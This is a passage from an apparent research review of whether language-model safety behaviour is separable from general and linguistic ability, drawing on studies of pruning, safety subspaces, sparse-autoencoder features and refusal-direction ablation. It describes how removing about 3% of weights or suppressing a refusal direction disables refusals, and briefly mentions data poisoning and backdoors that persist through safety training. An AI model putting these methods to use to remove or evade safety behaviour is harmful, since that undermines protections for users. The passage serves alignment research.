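Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that support safety behaviour in two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored each weight by its importance for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights were important for refusals but not among the most important for ordinary instructions. When they removed these weights, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests changed little.

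The 3% is what remains after Wei and colleagues subtracted the weights that ordinary instructions also need. It is evidence that part of a model's safety behaviour is separable, but it doesn't measure how much. Their example is a request for five steps to commit fraud. To refuse it, a model has to understand that the user wants a series of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal, and decline. The weights needed to understand the request are also needed for harmless requests, so the subtraction tends to exclude them from the 3%.

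Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, checked whether such a region depends on the prompts used to find it. They applied this method and two others to several models with ten datasets of harmful requests. To compare the ten regions, they divided the number of components found with every dataset by the number found with at least one. The result was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, but was as low as 0.01 for one method on one model. They conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region.

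This measure is strict because a component missing from just one of the ten regions counts against the overlap. A score of 0.29 is therefore compatible with a large core shared by all ten regions. If the regions are equal in size and each component outside the core appears in only one region, a score of 0.29 means that the core makes up 80% of every region. If each of those components instead appears in nine regions, the same score means that the core makes up 31%.

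Subtracting the weights needed for ordinary instructions lowered the measure. In one setting for Llama-2 7B, it fell from 0.29 to 0.18. For a method that works on whole rows or columns of weights, it fell from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19 across four models. If the subtracted components had been spread evenly through the regions, the measure would have stayed the same. The fall means the components found with every dataset are especially likely to be ones that ordinary instructions also need.

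Li and colleagues take this as a sign that safety and general ability are entangled in the weights. However, some of the shared components may be influential on any input. One of their scores multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of its usual input, so a large weight with a strong input ranks highly on almost any text. Such a weight would appear in both lists even if it didn't link refusal to grammar in particular.

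### Whether safety training has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety can be isolated in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They started from the difference between each model's weights before and after alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and safe. In each weight matrix, this difference is larger along some directions than others. Several proposed defences treat the subspace spanned by the directions where the difference is largest as a safety subspace, and try to protect it during further training.

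If this subspace is specific to safety, training on harmful examples should act through it more than training on harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the aligned models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful questions and answers. They then kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the subspace and measured its effect. As a control, they repeated this with an equal number of directions chosen at random from the same difference.

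For both kinds of training, the subspace contained about the same share of the total squared weight change as the random directions did. But the part of the change in the subspace usually affected behaviour more than the part in the random directions. The table gives the results for keeping a quarter of the directions. Maths accuracy is the share of correct answers on GSM8K, and another language model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

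| Model | Maths accuracy before and after full training | Maths accuracy with top / random directions | Harmfulness before and after full training | Harmfulness with top / random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 to 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 2.80 to 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.11 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 to 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 1.55 to 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 1.47 to 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.55 |
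| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 1.30 to 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.44 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 1.74 to 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions strongly affect learning in general, amplifying useful and harmful behaviour alike. This similarity is clearest in the two smallest models. In Llama-2 7B, the top directions produced 36% of the full rise in harmfulness and random directions produced 10%, compared with 40% and 30% for maths. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the top directions had no advantage for maths. Full training raised maths accuracy in the three larger models by only 0.07 to 0.11, so differences of 0.01 are too small to show whether the top directions contribute more to harmful training in those models.

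They also trained the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay in the top directions. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together, so this did not filter out the harmful training alone. Repeating the test on single layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B didn't separate the two either.

Another test compared the main directions of the weight changes themselves, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (one set contains the other). Two random sets of 400 directions at width 4,096 would score about 0.1. All pairs of changes scored above chance. The changes from alignment and harmful training were never the closest pair in any layer of any model. If safety had a subspace of its own, they should overlap most, because they push safety in opposite directions.

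In the main comparison, the weight changes from maths training and harmful training were the closest pair. Both runs started from the same model and used the same settings, which could make their weight changes similar whatever the data. But that doesn't explain the result for models that Ponkshe and colleagues had trained specifically for safety, where the safety change overlapped most with the maths change.

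They found a similar pattern in the activations. Prompts from a maths dataset and two harmful datasets activated overlapping sets of main directions, and the two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. This result is compatible with the finding of a refusal direction, because the test is not designed to detect a single direction. If harmful and maths prompts share 99 of their 100 main directions, the overlap score is 0.99 even if the remaining direction determines whether the model refuses.

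Ponkshe and colleagues consider the two findings compatible. Researchers can find directions that strongly affect refusal in a particular model, but this does not show that the model has a subspace that represents only safety and remains intact through further training.

In this study, "useful" behaviour means skill at maths acquired during the extra training, not language ability. The researchers also measured general ability with MMLU in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models. Accuracy stayed at 61–62% in the smaller model and 64–65% in the larger one, whatever part of the change they kept or removed, even though harmfulness varied. This result favours separability over the claim in step 4 of the argument that changing refusals disturbs general language ability.

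### Safety features and the language of a prompt

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to measure the overlap between safety features and language-identity features. Language-identity features indicate which human language a prompt is in, such as Hindi or German. A feature that identifies Hindi text doesn't parse Hindi sentences, so its overlap with a safety feature doesn't measure how closely refusal is tied to language abilities such as handling syntax or negation.

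They gave each model potentially harmful questions about technology in eight languages, and three other models judged the answers. For each layer and language, they selected the five features whose activity best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language. To measure overlap, they took each safety feature's largest inner product with any of the five language features and averaged the results over the five safety features.

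In the early layers, the overlap was 0.152 to 0.271 in Llama, 0.124 to 0.274 in Qwen and 0.090 to 0.220 in Gemma. By chance, the largest of five inner products would be about 0.018 at Llama's width of 4,096 and 0.05 at a width of 512. Llama's lowest early value is more than eight times the chance value at that model's width, and random directions would overlap that much only in a space of about 59 dimensions.

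An overlap this far above chance in a wide model suggests a cause other than crowding. One possible cause is how Upadhyaya and Sikdar selected features. They chose the safety features separately for each language, so they could have included a feature for dangerous requests in Hindi, which might naturally point in a similar direction to a feature for Hindi text.

A feature that appears in both lists raises the measured overlap, because its inner product with itself is 1, which adds 0.2 to an average over five features. The lists sometimes shared a feature in the early layers, so part of the overlap there comes from shared features rather than neighbouring ones. For German in the middle layers of Llama, the harm and language lists had no feature in common, and the overlap was still 0.224, about 12 times the chance value.

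Learned directions are also not random and may lie mostly within a small part of the space, which would raise the overlap expected by chance. In layer 25 of Llama, Upadhyaya and Sikdar found an overlap of only 0.021 between the harm features for English and those for Hindi, so two groups of learned directions can overlap about as little as random ones. But they picked this pair to illustrate low similarity, so it may not be typical of the layer.

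### Differences that width cannot explain

The models differed most in their late layers. The overlap between harm and language features averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, and reached 0.57 for Hindi in Qwen. In Gemma, it was only 0.08 to 0.13.

Chance overlap is inversely proportional to the square root of width, so width would explain the difference between Qwen and Gemma only if Gemma were at least seven times as wide. Qwen is 3,584 dimensions wide, so Gemma would need more than 25,000 dimensions, about three times the top of the range that Guha gives for language models. Overlap also rose towards the output in Llama and Qwen and fell in Gemma, although the residual stream has the same width in every layer of each model.

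Differences between the autoencoders may explain some of the difference between models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own for Llama and Qwen, with dictionaries of about 33,000 and 115,000 directions respectively. For Gemma they used published autoencoders with 16,384 directions, which other researchers had trained on the model before its chat training. They cite evidence that such autoencoders also work well on the chat version, but the autoencoders may still miss features that chat training created or strengthened. Feature splitting may also contribute, since the models rank in the same order by dictionary size and by late-layer overlap, with Qwen highest and Gemma lowest.

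### Side effects of changing safety features

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also tested whether overlap predicts side effects. In one experiment, they suppressed harm features in Llama while it answered a second set of harmful prompts. The table shows the results for four languages. Language loss is the drop in the share of lines written in the prompt's language.

| Language | Overlap of harm and language features | Fall in harmful answers (percentage points) | Language loss (percentage points) | Fully fluent answers afterwards |
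|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.18 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 93% |
| Arabic | 0.33 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 88% |
| Chinese | 0.41 | 6.8 | 22.5 | 80% |
| Vietnamese | 0.47 | 6.9 | 19.5 | 80% |

Harmful answers fell by about the same amount in every language, so the side effects can be compared across languages. They were generally larger where the overlap was larger, although Chinese had larger side effects than Vietnamese despite a smaller overlap. These differences arose within one model, so the model's width can't explain them. Fluency is closer to linguistic ability than language identity is, but the figures cover only answers given after the intervention, and Llama may already have been less fluent in Chinese and Vietnamese.

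The Hindi results for the three models are harder to interpret. Suppressing harm features reduced harmful answers from 27% to 8% in Llama and from 51% to 20% in Qwen. Both models then wrote noticeably less Hindi, and 76% of Llama's answers and 79% of Qwen's were fully fluent. Gemma, where the overlap was only 0.04, kept answering in Hindi, and 95% of its answers were fully fluent. But its harmful answers fell only from 11% to 8%, so the side effects may have been small because the intervention had little effect. The judges were also told to count incoherent answers as harmless, so some of the apparent safety gain in Llama and Qwen may come from incoherent answers.

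In the most direct test of overlap, Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones in one of Qwen's late layers. When the features overlapped strongly with language identity (about 0.45), the share of Vietnamese lines fell by 61 percentage points and harmful answers fell by 4.0 points. When they used features in the same layer that were nearly perpendicular to language identity (overlaps of 0.03 to 0.04), the share of Vietnamese lines changed by only about one point, but harmful answers still fell by 2.4 points. The layer therefore contained some safety features closely tied to language identity and others almost independent of it.

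## Whether the overlap is greater in smaller models

Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and caution that their findings may not apply to other sizes. Testing the argument from limited capacity requires comparing models of different sizes. Ideally, researchers would take several models that differ only in width and measure how much refusal overlaps with features for syntax or negation in each. They would compare the results with the overlap expected by chance at each width, then change the models' refusals and test whether language ability declines more in the narrower ones.

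Published model families don't isolate the effect of width, because their members also differ in other ways. Small models often learn by distillation, which means training on a larger model's outputs. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, note that Qwen3-8B learned to reason this way from a model with 235 billion parameters, without the reinforcement learning used to train the larger model. Parameter counts are also only a rough guide to width. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B are both 5,120 dimensions wide, but the larger one has more layers and more neurons in each layer.

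### Overlap between directions at several sizes

Du and Hu (2026) come fairly close to running the geometric half of this test in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*. They wanted to know why chat models answer questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they compared the refusal direction with a direction that separates impossible maths and coding questions from answerable ones. Spotting an impossible question is a general ability with no obvious link to safety, though it isn't a core linguistic ability. If small models have to share space more between abilities, the two directions should overlap more in them.

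Du and Hu first measured the overlap as the inner product of the two directions in the whole space, which averaged 0.24 over the 22 combinations of model and subject. They then measured it after removing the 100 directions along which answerable questions vary most, which they take to reflect topic, format and sentence structure. The average overlap fell to 0.087, though individual values were still 2 to 13 times those for random directions. On average, the removed directions accounted for 81% of the overlap in the whole space.

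Most of this overlap therefore lies in the part of the space that carries ordinary properties of a prompt, including its syntax. Step 3 of the argument predicts something similar. But each direction comes from comparing two sets of prompts, which may also differ in topic and wording. Those differences would produce the same result even if the model's capacity were not limited.

The table gives results for seven of the models, with maths listed before coding. The last column shows the average overlap after removal multiplied by √m, where m is the width, so chance gives a value of about 1 for every model.

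| Model | Width | Overlap in the whole space | Overlap after removal | Average after removal × √m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 2,048 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,560 | 0.53 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8,192 | 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.10 / 0.04 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 7.2 |
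| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.24 / 0.19 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 7.4 |

The Qwen3 models show no clear trend. Their whole-space overlap falls with size for coding but not for maths, and the scaled values are almost equal. SmolLM2-1.7B, the smallest model, has the lowest scaled value of all 11, the opposite of what we would expect if limited capacity increased overlap. Gemma-3-4B has by far the highest overlap in the whole space, but the other small models don't show similarly high overlap.

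The low value for SmolLM2 may partly reflect noise. Du and Hu estimated each refusal direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. If the estimate has an inner product of 0.7 with the model's true refusal direction, and the error is unrelated to anything else, the measured overlap will be about 30% too low. Small models that refuse less consistently could be more prone to this underestimate.

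The Qwen2.5 models, an older family, give the argument some support. Du and Hu found an overlap of 0.114 at 7 billion parameters, 0.085 at 14 billion and 0.071 at 32 billion. Multiplying these by √m gives 6.8, 6.1 and 5.1, so the overlap falls faster than chance overlap would. But the two larger models have the same width, so width can't explain the difference between them.

The experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues, described in the previous section, also allow a comparison between two sizes of Qwen2.5. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the directions that alignment had changed most produced 43% of the maths gain, compared with 21% for random directions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they produced none of it. For harmful training, the percentage was higher for these directions than for random ones in both models, at 46% against 20% in the smaller and 32% against 17% in the larger.

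Alignment and maths therefore seem to share more directions in the smaller Qwen model, which fits the argument. The two Llama models in the study show a similar tendency, though they come from different generations. The Qwen comparison is fragile, however, because the larger model's full maths gain was so small.

Comparisons across families are even harder to interpret, because an effect of width would have to be very large to stand out against the differences Upadhyaya and Sikdar found between models of similar size.

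### The cost of safety training

If step 4 holds and is stronger in small models, training a model to refuse should reduce general ability more in a small model than in a large one. Early work on the alignment tax seemed to fit this. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) summarises the best-known result, from Bai and colleagues (2022). Training from human feedback lowered scores on general tests for models below about 10 billion parameters, but raised them for models with 13 and 52 billion.

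Overlap alone cannot explain why safety training raised the larger models' test scores. Even if safety and general ability were completely separate, the scores would only have stayed the same. The training must also have taught the larger models something useful for the tests, perhaps how to follow instructions. Small models may have lost more ability, or they may have gained less from the same training.

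Safety measures can reduce performance even when they don't change a model's weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gave models a prompt that presented them as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Among models that had trained further on code, the smaller ones did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The paper suggests that the prompt may confuse smaller models. Because the prompt adds nothing to the weights, it can't have made new safety features take up space that language features were using. The capacity argument could still hold if a long prompt activates more features at once and so causes more interference in a narrow model. But on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did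 not depend significantly on size.

Canale also cites evidence that the alignment tax behaves like forgetting. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, adding further training on the original text greatly reduced the tax. Averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment also helps. Neither remedy increases the model's capacity, so at least part of the tax doesn't come from limited capacity.

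To compare how much ability models of different sizes lose through safety training, researchers also need to bring every model to the same level of safety. Otherwise, a model may lose little ability only because it has learned little about refusing. *Safety Tax* (2025) illustrates this problem in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Training them on direct refusals restored more safety than training on SafeChain, a set of safe worked-out answers, but reduced reasoning accuracy more. SafeChain reduced harmfulness less in a model with 32 billion parameters than in the others, so that model's loss of accuracy can't be compared directly with theirs.

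Canale proposes measuring the ability lost when each model reaches a fixed safety target, but found no earlier paper that measured the burden of alignment in this way across sizes. His own pilot study measures a related quantity, the computation needed to reach the target. It applies one training recipe to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fits the formula

B = aN^α

where N is the number of parameters, B is the computation needed, and a and α are constants. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model.

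For answers in which a model states a risky disposition, α was 0.48, so the fitted computation rises about 11-fold across this 144-fold range of sizes. If the computation per training example is proportional to N, the largest model needs only about a thirteenth as many examples as the smallest. For false answers, α was −0.05, so the computation hardly changed. Both results held in a second family, Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For sycophancy, α was 0.89, and the pilot could not establish whether the computation grows more slowly than model size.

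Small models therefore need more examples, at least for some kinds of safety training. This is consistent with their having less capacity, but they may also start with worse answers or learn less from each example. In Canale's results, the advantage of size shrinks towards the top of the range, where α approaches 1. The number of examples needed to change a behaviour also doesn't show how the change affects language ability.

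Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, measured general ability before and after a different kind of safety-related training. They trained nine chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to recognise when an attack had produced one of their earlier answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 4.4 in one with 8 billion. The other seven models lost less, including two with only 4 billion parameters. Two methods that use rewards or preferences instead changed accuracy by no more than one point in any of the nine models.

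The training method and model family mattered more than size here. The training also unintentionally made most of the models easier to attack. The largest increase in successful attacks was 28.6 percentage points, in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, under a method that changed its MMLU accuracy by at most one point. This is clear evidence that safety behaviour is separable from language ability in a large model, but it doesn't show that a small one would behave differently.

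### Side effects of suppressing refusal

Researchers can also suppress refusal in a trained model and check whether its other abilities get worse. This tests step 4 more directly, because it doesn't mix safety training with training in following instructions. Arditi and colleagues found little effect on general ability, but they reported those results for the largest model in each family, where the argument predicts the least damage.

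Nguyen and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions. As a control, they made the same kind of change along a random direction. They also measured how much suppressing refusal changed responses to harmless prompts, across a wider range of model sizes. For this, they used the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same.

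| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU with refusal suppressed (%) | MMLU after random change (%) | Change on harmless prompts (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | – | – | 0.03–0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 0.03–0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | – | – | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 0.03–0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 0.03–0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | 72.6 | 74.8 | – |
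| Gemma-3-4B | – | – | – | 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 0.74 |

Qwen3-32B, the largest of the six models, had the biggest drop in MMLU accuracy, 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy in the other five changed by at most 0.7 points. This is the reverse of what the argument predicts, but the evidence is weak because of sampling error. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error of a single score is 1.4 points. If the models answered the same questions each time, the standard error of the difference depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. It is 0.7 points if 5% changed, in which case the drop is probably real, but 1.2 points if 15% changed, in which case the drop could be chance.

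The figures for harmless prompts look more favourable to the argument. In the Gemma models, the change falls steadily as size increases, from 5.65 to 0.74. If a model was certain of its next token before the intervention, a change of 5.65 would mean that the token's probability had dropped to 0.4%, and a change of 0.74 would mean that it had dropped to 48%. In the Qwen3 models, the change falls from 0.41 at 4 billion parameters to at most 0.09 at 8 and 14 billion.

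However, these numbers depend on how Nguyen and colleagues chose the refusal direction for each model. They preferred directions that changed harmless responses by less than 0.1, and accepted up to 0.5 if none qualified. No direction met even the looser limit in any Gemma model, so they chose the one that suppressed refusal most, whatever its side effects. The Gemma figures therefore don't show how small the side effects could be at each size. The Qwen3 comparison is somewhat better, since they found directions with small side effects at 8 and 14 billion parameters but not at 4 billion. But Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model in the study, also had such a direction. The researchers chose the directions using at most 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, so they could have missed better ones.

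Suppressing refusal in Gemma-3-12B substantially changed its responses to harmless prompts, yet its MMLU score rose by 0.1 points. Each MMLU answer is a single letter, so a model could write much worse prose and still get the same score. The lack of damage in the table is good evidence that these models kept their factual knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they kept their command of language.

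If refusal and language features overlapped only by chance, suppressing refusal would remove, on average, 0.13% of a language feature's squared length at width 768 and 0.012% at width 8,192. The loss is more than ten times greater in the narrower model, but it is probably too small to notice at any realistic width. A visible side effect would therefore suggest an overlap well beyond chance, or a link that arises in later layers.

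Some side effects don't depend on refusal. Nguyen and colleagues asked models whether they had meant to give certain answers, some written freely and some forced by an attack. Before refusal was suppressed, Qwen3-14B was 42 percentage points more likely to say it had meant the free answers than the forced ones. Suppressing refusal almost eliminated this difference, but so did changing a random direction. Without this random control, the effect would have looked like a specific link between refusal and self-recognition. In Gemma-3-27B, random changes did not reduce the difference.

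Yamaguchi and colleagues found greater losses in four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Suppressing refusal typically reduced the models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30% of their original value. They conclude that refusal is harder to separate cleanly from general ability in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models.

Width doesn't explain the contrast with the MMLU results. Both studies include Qwen3-8B, which Nguyen and colleagues ran with its reasoning switched off. Another of the reasoning models is a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. The type of test may matter more, because reasoning tests require long answers in which small errors can add up. If an intervention has a 0.2% chance of spoiling each step, and one spoiled step ruins the answer, a 100-step solution fails 18% of the time. The same intervention would hardly affect a question that needs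 only a single letter.

The four reasoning models also can't show whether losses grow as models get smaller, because the four differ in too many other ways. Three learned to reason by distillation. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and its developers trained it to reason about safety policies.

### When other training changes safety

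Step 4 also works in reverse, since entanglement should make a model's safety behaviour change when the model learns something else. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause broad misbehaviour. A stronger effect in small models could support the argument, but Canale notes that this work doesn't include a controlled comparison of sizes.

Canale cites a study of data poisoning, where a small number of harmful examples is mixed into the training data. Among models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones were more susceptible. He also cites work in which backdoors (behaviours set off by a hidden trigger) survived safety training best in the largest models.

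These results don't refute the argument, because a large model may learn more from a few examples. To test for entanglement, researchers would have to train each model on the harmful examples until its safety behaviour had changed by the same amount, and then compare the effects on language ability.

Compressing a single model would avoid many of the differences between members of a family, because the data and original safety training would stay the same. Researchers could remove weights or neurons (pruning) or store the weights with less precision (quantisation), and test refusals and grammar at each stage. But a compressed model would still differ from one that was small from the start, because it inherits an arrangement of features that formed with ample capacity, while a small model has to arrange its features within limited capacity during training. If refusals and grammar deteriorated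 together, general damage from compression could also be the cause, so the test would need to track unrelated abilities as well.

### Why weak safety is not evidence of entanglement

Entanglement means that safety and language ability change together, so small models that answer harmful requests do not by themselves support the argument. Suppose a small model answers 40% of harmful requests. If further training reduces this to 5% without affecting its grammar, its safety was weak but not entangled with its grammar. Another model could refuse every harmful request and still be entangled, losing much of its grammar when someone suppresses its refusals. Entanglement can even protect safety behaviour, because removing that behaviour then damages the model.

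A small model may also be unsafe because it lacks the features that safe behaviour requires. *aiXamine* (2026) compares models within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and concludes that a model must reach a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour. Below that size, it may be unable to generalise safety principles. Like the loss of features in narrow toy models, this is an effect of limited capacity that involves no overlap with grammar.

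The amount and type of safety training often matter more than size. *aiXamine* finds that models with the same basic design can differ greatly in safety depending on their later training. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), the larger of the four models tested were significantly safer at the outset. After training on 1,000 examples, however, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original Qwen2.5-72B, which has nine times as many parameters. The small model could evidently behave more safely than its original training had made it.

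It isn't clear that small models are generally less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no consistent relation between size and safety, and reports that larger models tend to be more vulnerable to attack in most open model families. Canale's review lists conflicting results. In one study, models trained from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, but another found no correlation between size and robustness within families from 7 to 70 billion.

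Unnecessary refusals would be a more specific sign of interference. If real models used a simple threshold to decide when to refuse, as in the earlier calculation of false refusal readings, small models should refuse far more harmless questions than large ones.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) measures a related effect with questions about culture. Chat models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones. Across 17 models with known parameter counts, the gap between these rates was not significantly related to size (rank correlation 0.17, p = 0.52), but it increased with successive stages of alignment training in two model families. However, interference should also increase refusals of benign questions, so subtracting them removes part of the effect. Comparing refusal rates for benign questions alone across the sizes of one family would be a better test.

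## Causes of shared representation other than lack of room

Researchers have measured overlaps well above chance between safety features and other features in models with thousands of dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions is probably not the only cause. Features may overlap because they occur together in text, or because of the model's initial weights. Refusing a request may also depend on understanding the sentence, and safety training may use too few examples or examples that are too similar. The overlap should change differently under each of these causes as a model gets wider.

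### Features that occur together

Most of the calculations so far, including the capacity budget of Scherlis and colleagues, assume that features are independent, which makes interference pure noise. When features are correlated, interference from one can help a decoder read the other. Suppose two on/off features share one dimension and each is active on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, representing them in opposite directions gives an average squared error of 0.02, while representing them in the same direction, each with a weight of 0.71, gives 0.09. If they are active together on 9% of inputs, opposite directions give an error of 0.18, because the features cancel whenever both are active, while the same direction gives 0.01. Representing only one of the features gives 0.10 whether or not they are correlated.

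In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, correlated features had perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room, their directions were as close together as possible. With even less room, the network merged them into one direction that represented what they had in common. Features that rarely occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied correlations from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. A network of the same design as the earlier toy model compressed each list of 10,000 zeros and ones into m numbers and tried to rebuild it. Before the ReLU, its reading of word i is

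|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over the other words. If wᵢ is shorter than 1, the first term is too small, but correlated words can make up the difference. In a network without the ReLU, they do so exactly if the data vary along no more than m independent directions.

Real text only comes close to this condition. "Christmas" on its own gave a reading of about 0.2 instead of 1, but other words, such as "December", could raise it. They improved the reading in 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas". When "December" appeared without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. The names of the Beatles were almost unreadable in isolation, but in context the network explained more than half of their variance.

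This kind of sharing produces clusters. At a width of 200, words grouped by category, and the science words formed smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The months formed a circle, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. No two months were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of their variance. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, although they trained it to list the words it had seen rather than to predict the next one.

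Even words that the network reconstructed poorly appeared in the right clusters. A narrow language model might likewise group a nerve agent with other chemicals but be unable to distinguish it from a harmless compound.

The clusters were weaker at a width of 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. If each word has its own direction of length 1 and the ReLU filters out the interference, the squared weights add up to about 10,000. Projecting the words onto m shared directions reduces that total to m. Weight decay penalises the total, so it favours sharing even when the network has more room.

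Correlation explains overlap with topics better than overlap with grammar. Suppose one text in a thousand contains a harmful request, and a syntax feature is active on 80% of texts, including all the harmful ones. Knowing that the syntax feature is active raises the probability of a harmful request only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. A weapons feature active on 0.5% of texts, again including all the harmful ones, would raise it to 1 in 5. The syntax feature is more informative during safety training than it is in this example. If half the training prompts are harmful, and the feature is active on all of those and on 80% of the harmless ones, it raises the probability from 50% to about 56%.

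*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows in toy models that a sparse autoencoder can mix concepts that occur together to reconstruct activations with fewer active directions. Some of the measured overlap between safety and language features may therefore come from the autoencoder instead of the model.

### Accidents of training

Features can share a neuron even when each could have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, 2024) showed this in a toy network with at least as many neurons as features. The network reconstructs its input, in which only one feature is active at a time, and its loss includes L1 regularisation, a penalty on the total activity of the neurons.

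The weights start at random values, so each feature has a slightly larger weight on one neuron than on the others. Learning to represent the feature increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. The small weights therefore shrink to zero and the largest one grows, until the feature depends on a single neuron.

With m neurons, two features start with their largest weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. With d features, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is about

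d² / (4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 pairs with 256 neurons and 4 pairs with 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues ran experiments over this range, and the results agreed well with the formula. They found that noise in the neurons can also cause accidental sharing.

These features have opposite directions, so they overlap, unlike the perpendicular features in the earlier rotation example. But with 4,096 neurons, any particular pair, such as refusal and negation, would have only a 1 in 8,192 chance of sharing a neuron, so chance is a poor explanation for an overlap that appears in model after model. The sharing also persists only because the two features are never active together. A question about how not to produce a toxic gas activates features for both negation and danger, so training would tend to separate them.

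*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) also shows that initialisation matters. A network whose neurons started with negative biases reached a lower loss than the best network trained with L1 regularisation, and its neurons were about as specific to single features. In these networks, a weak L1 penalty left more neurons polysemantic, and a strong one hurt performance. So regularisation can separate features in one network and preserve accidental sharing in another. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each proposed cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

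### Language skills that refusal depends on

A user might ask how to make chlorine gas, how to avoid making it, or who first made it. All three questions have the same dangerous subject, but only the first calls for a refusal. To refuse only that one, a model has to recognise the subject, register the negation in "avoid", and notice whether the user wants instructions. As in the earlier example about cleaning a bathroom, extra width would not remove this dependence on language.

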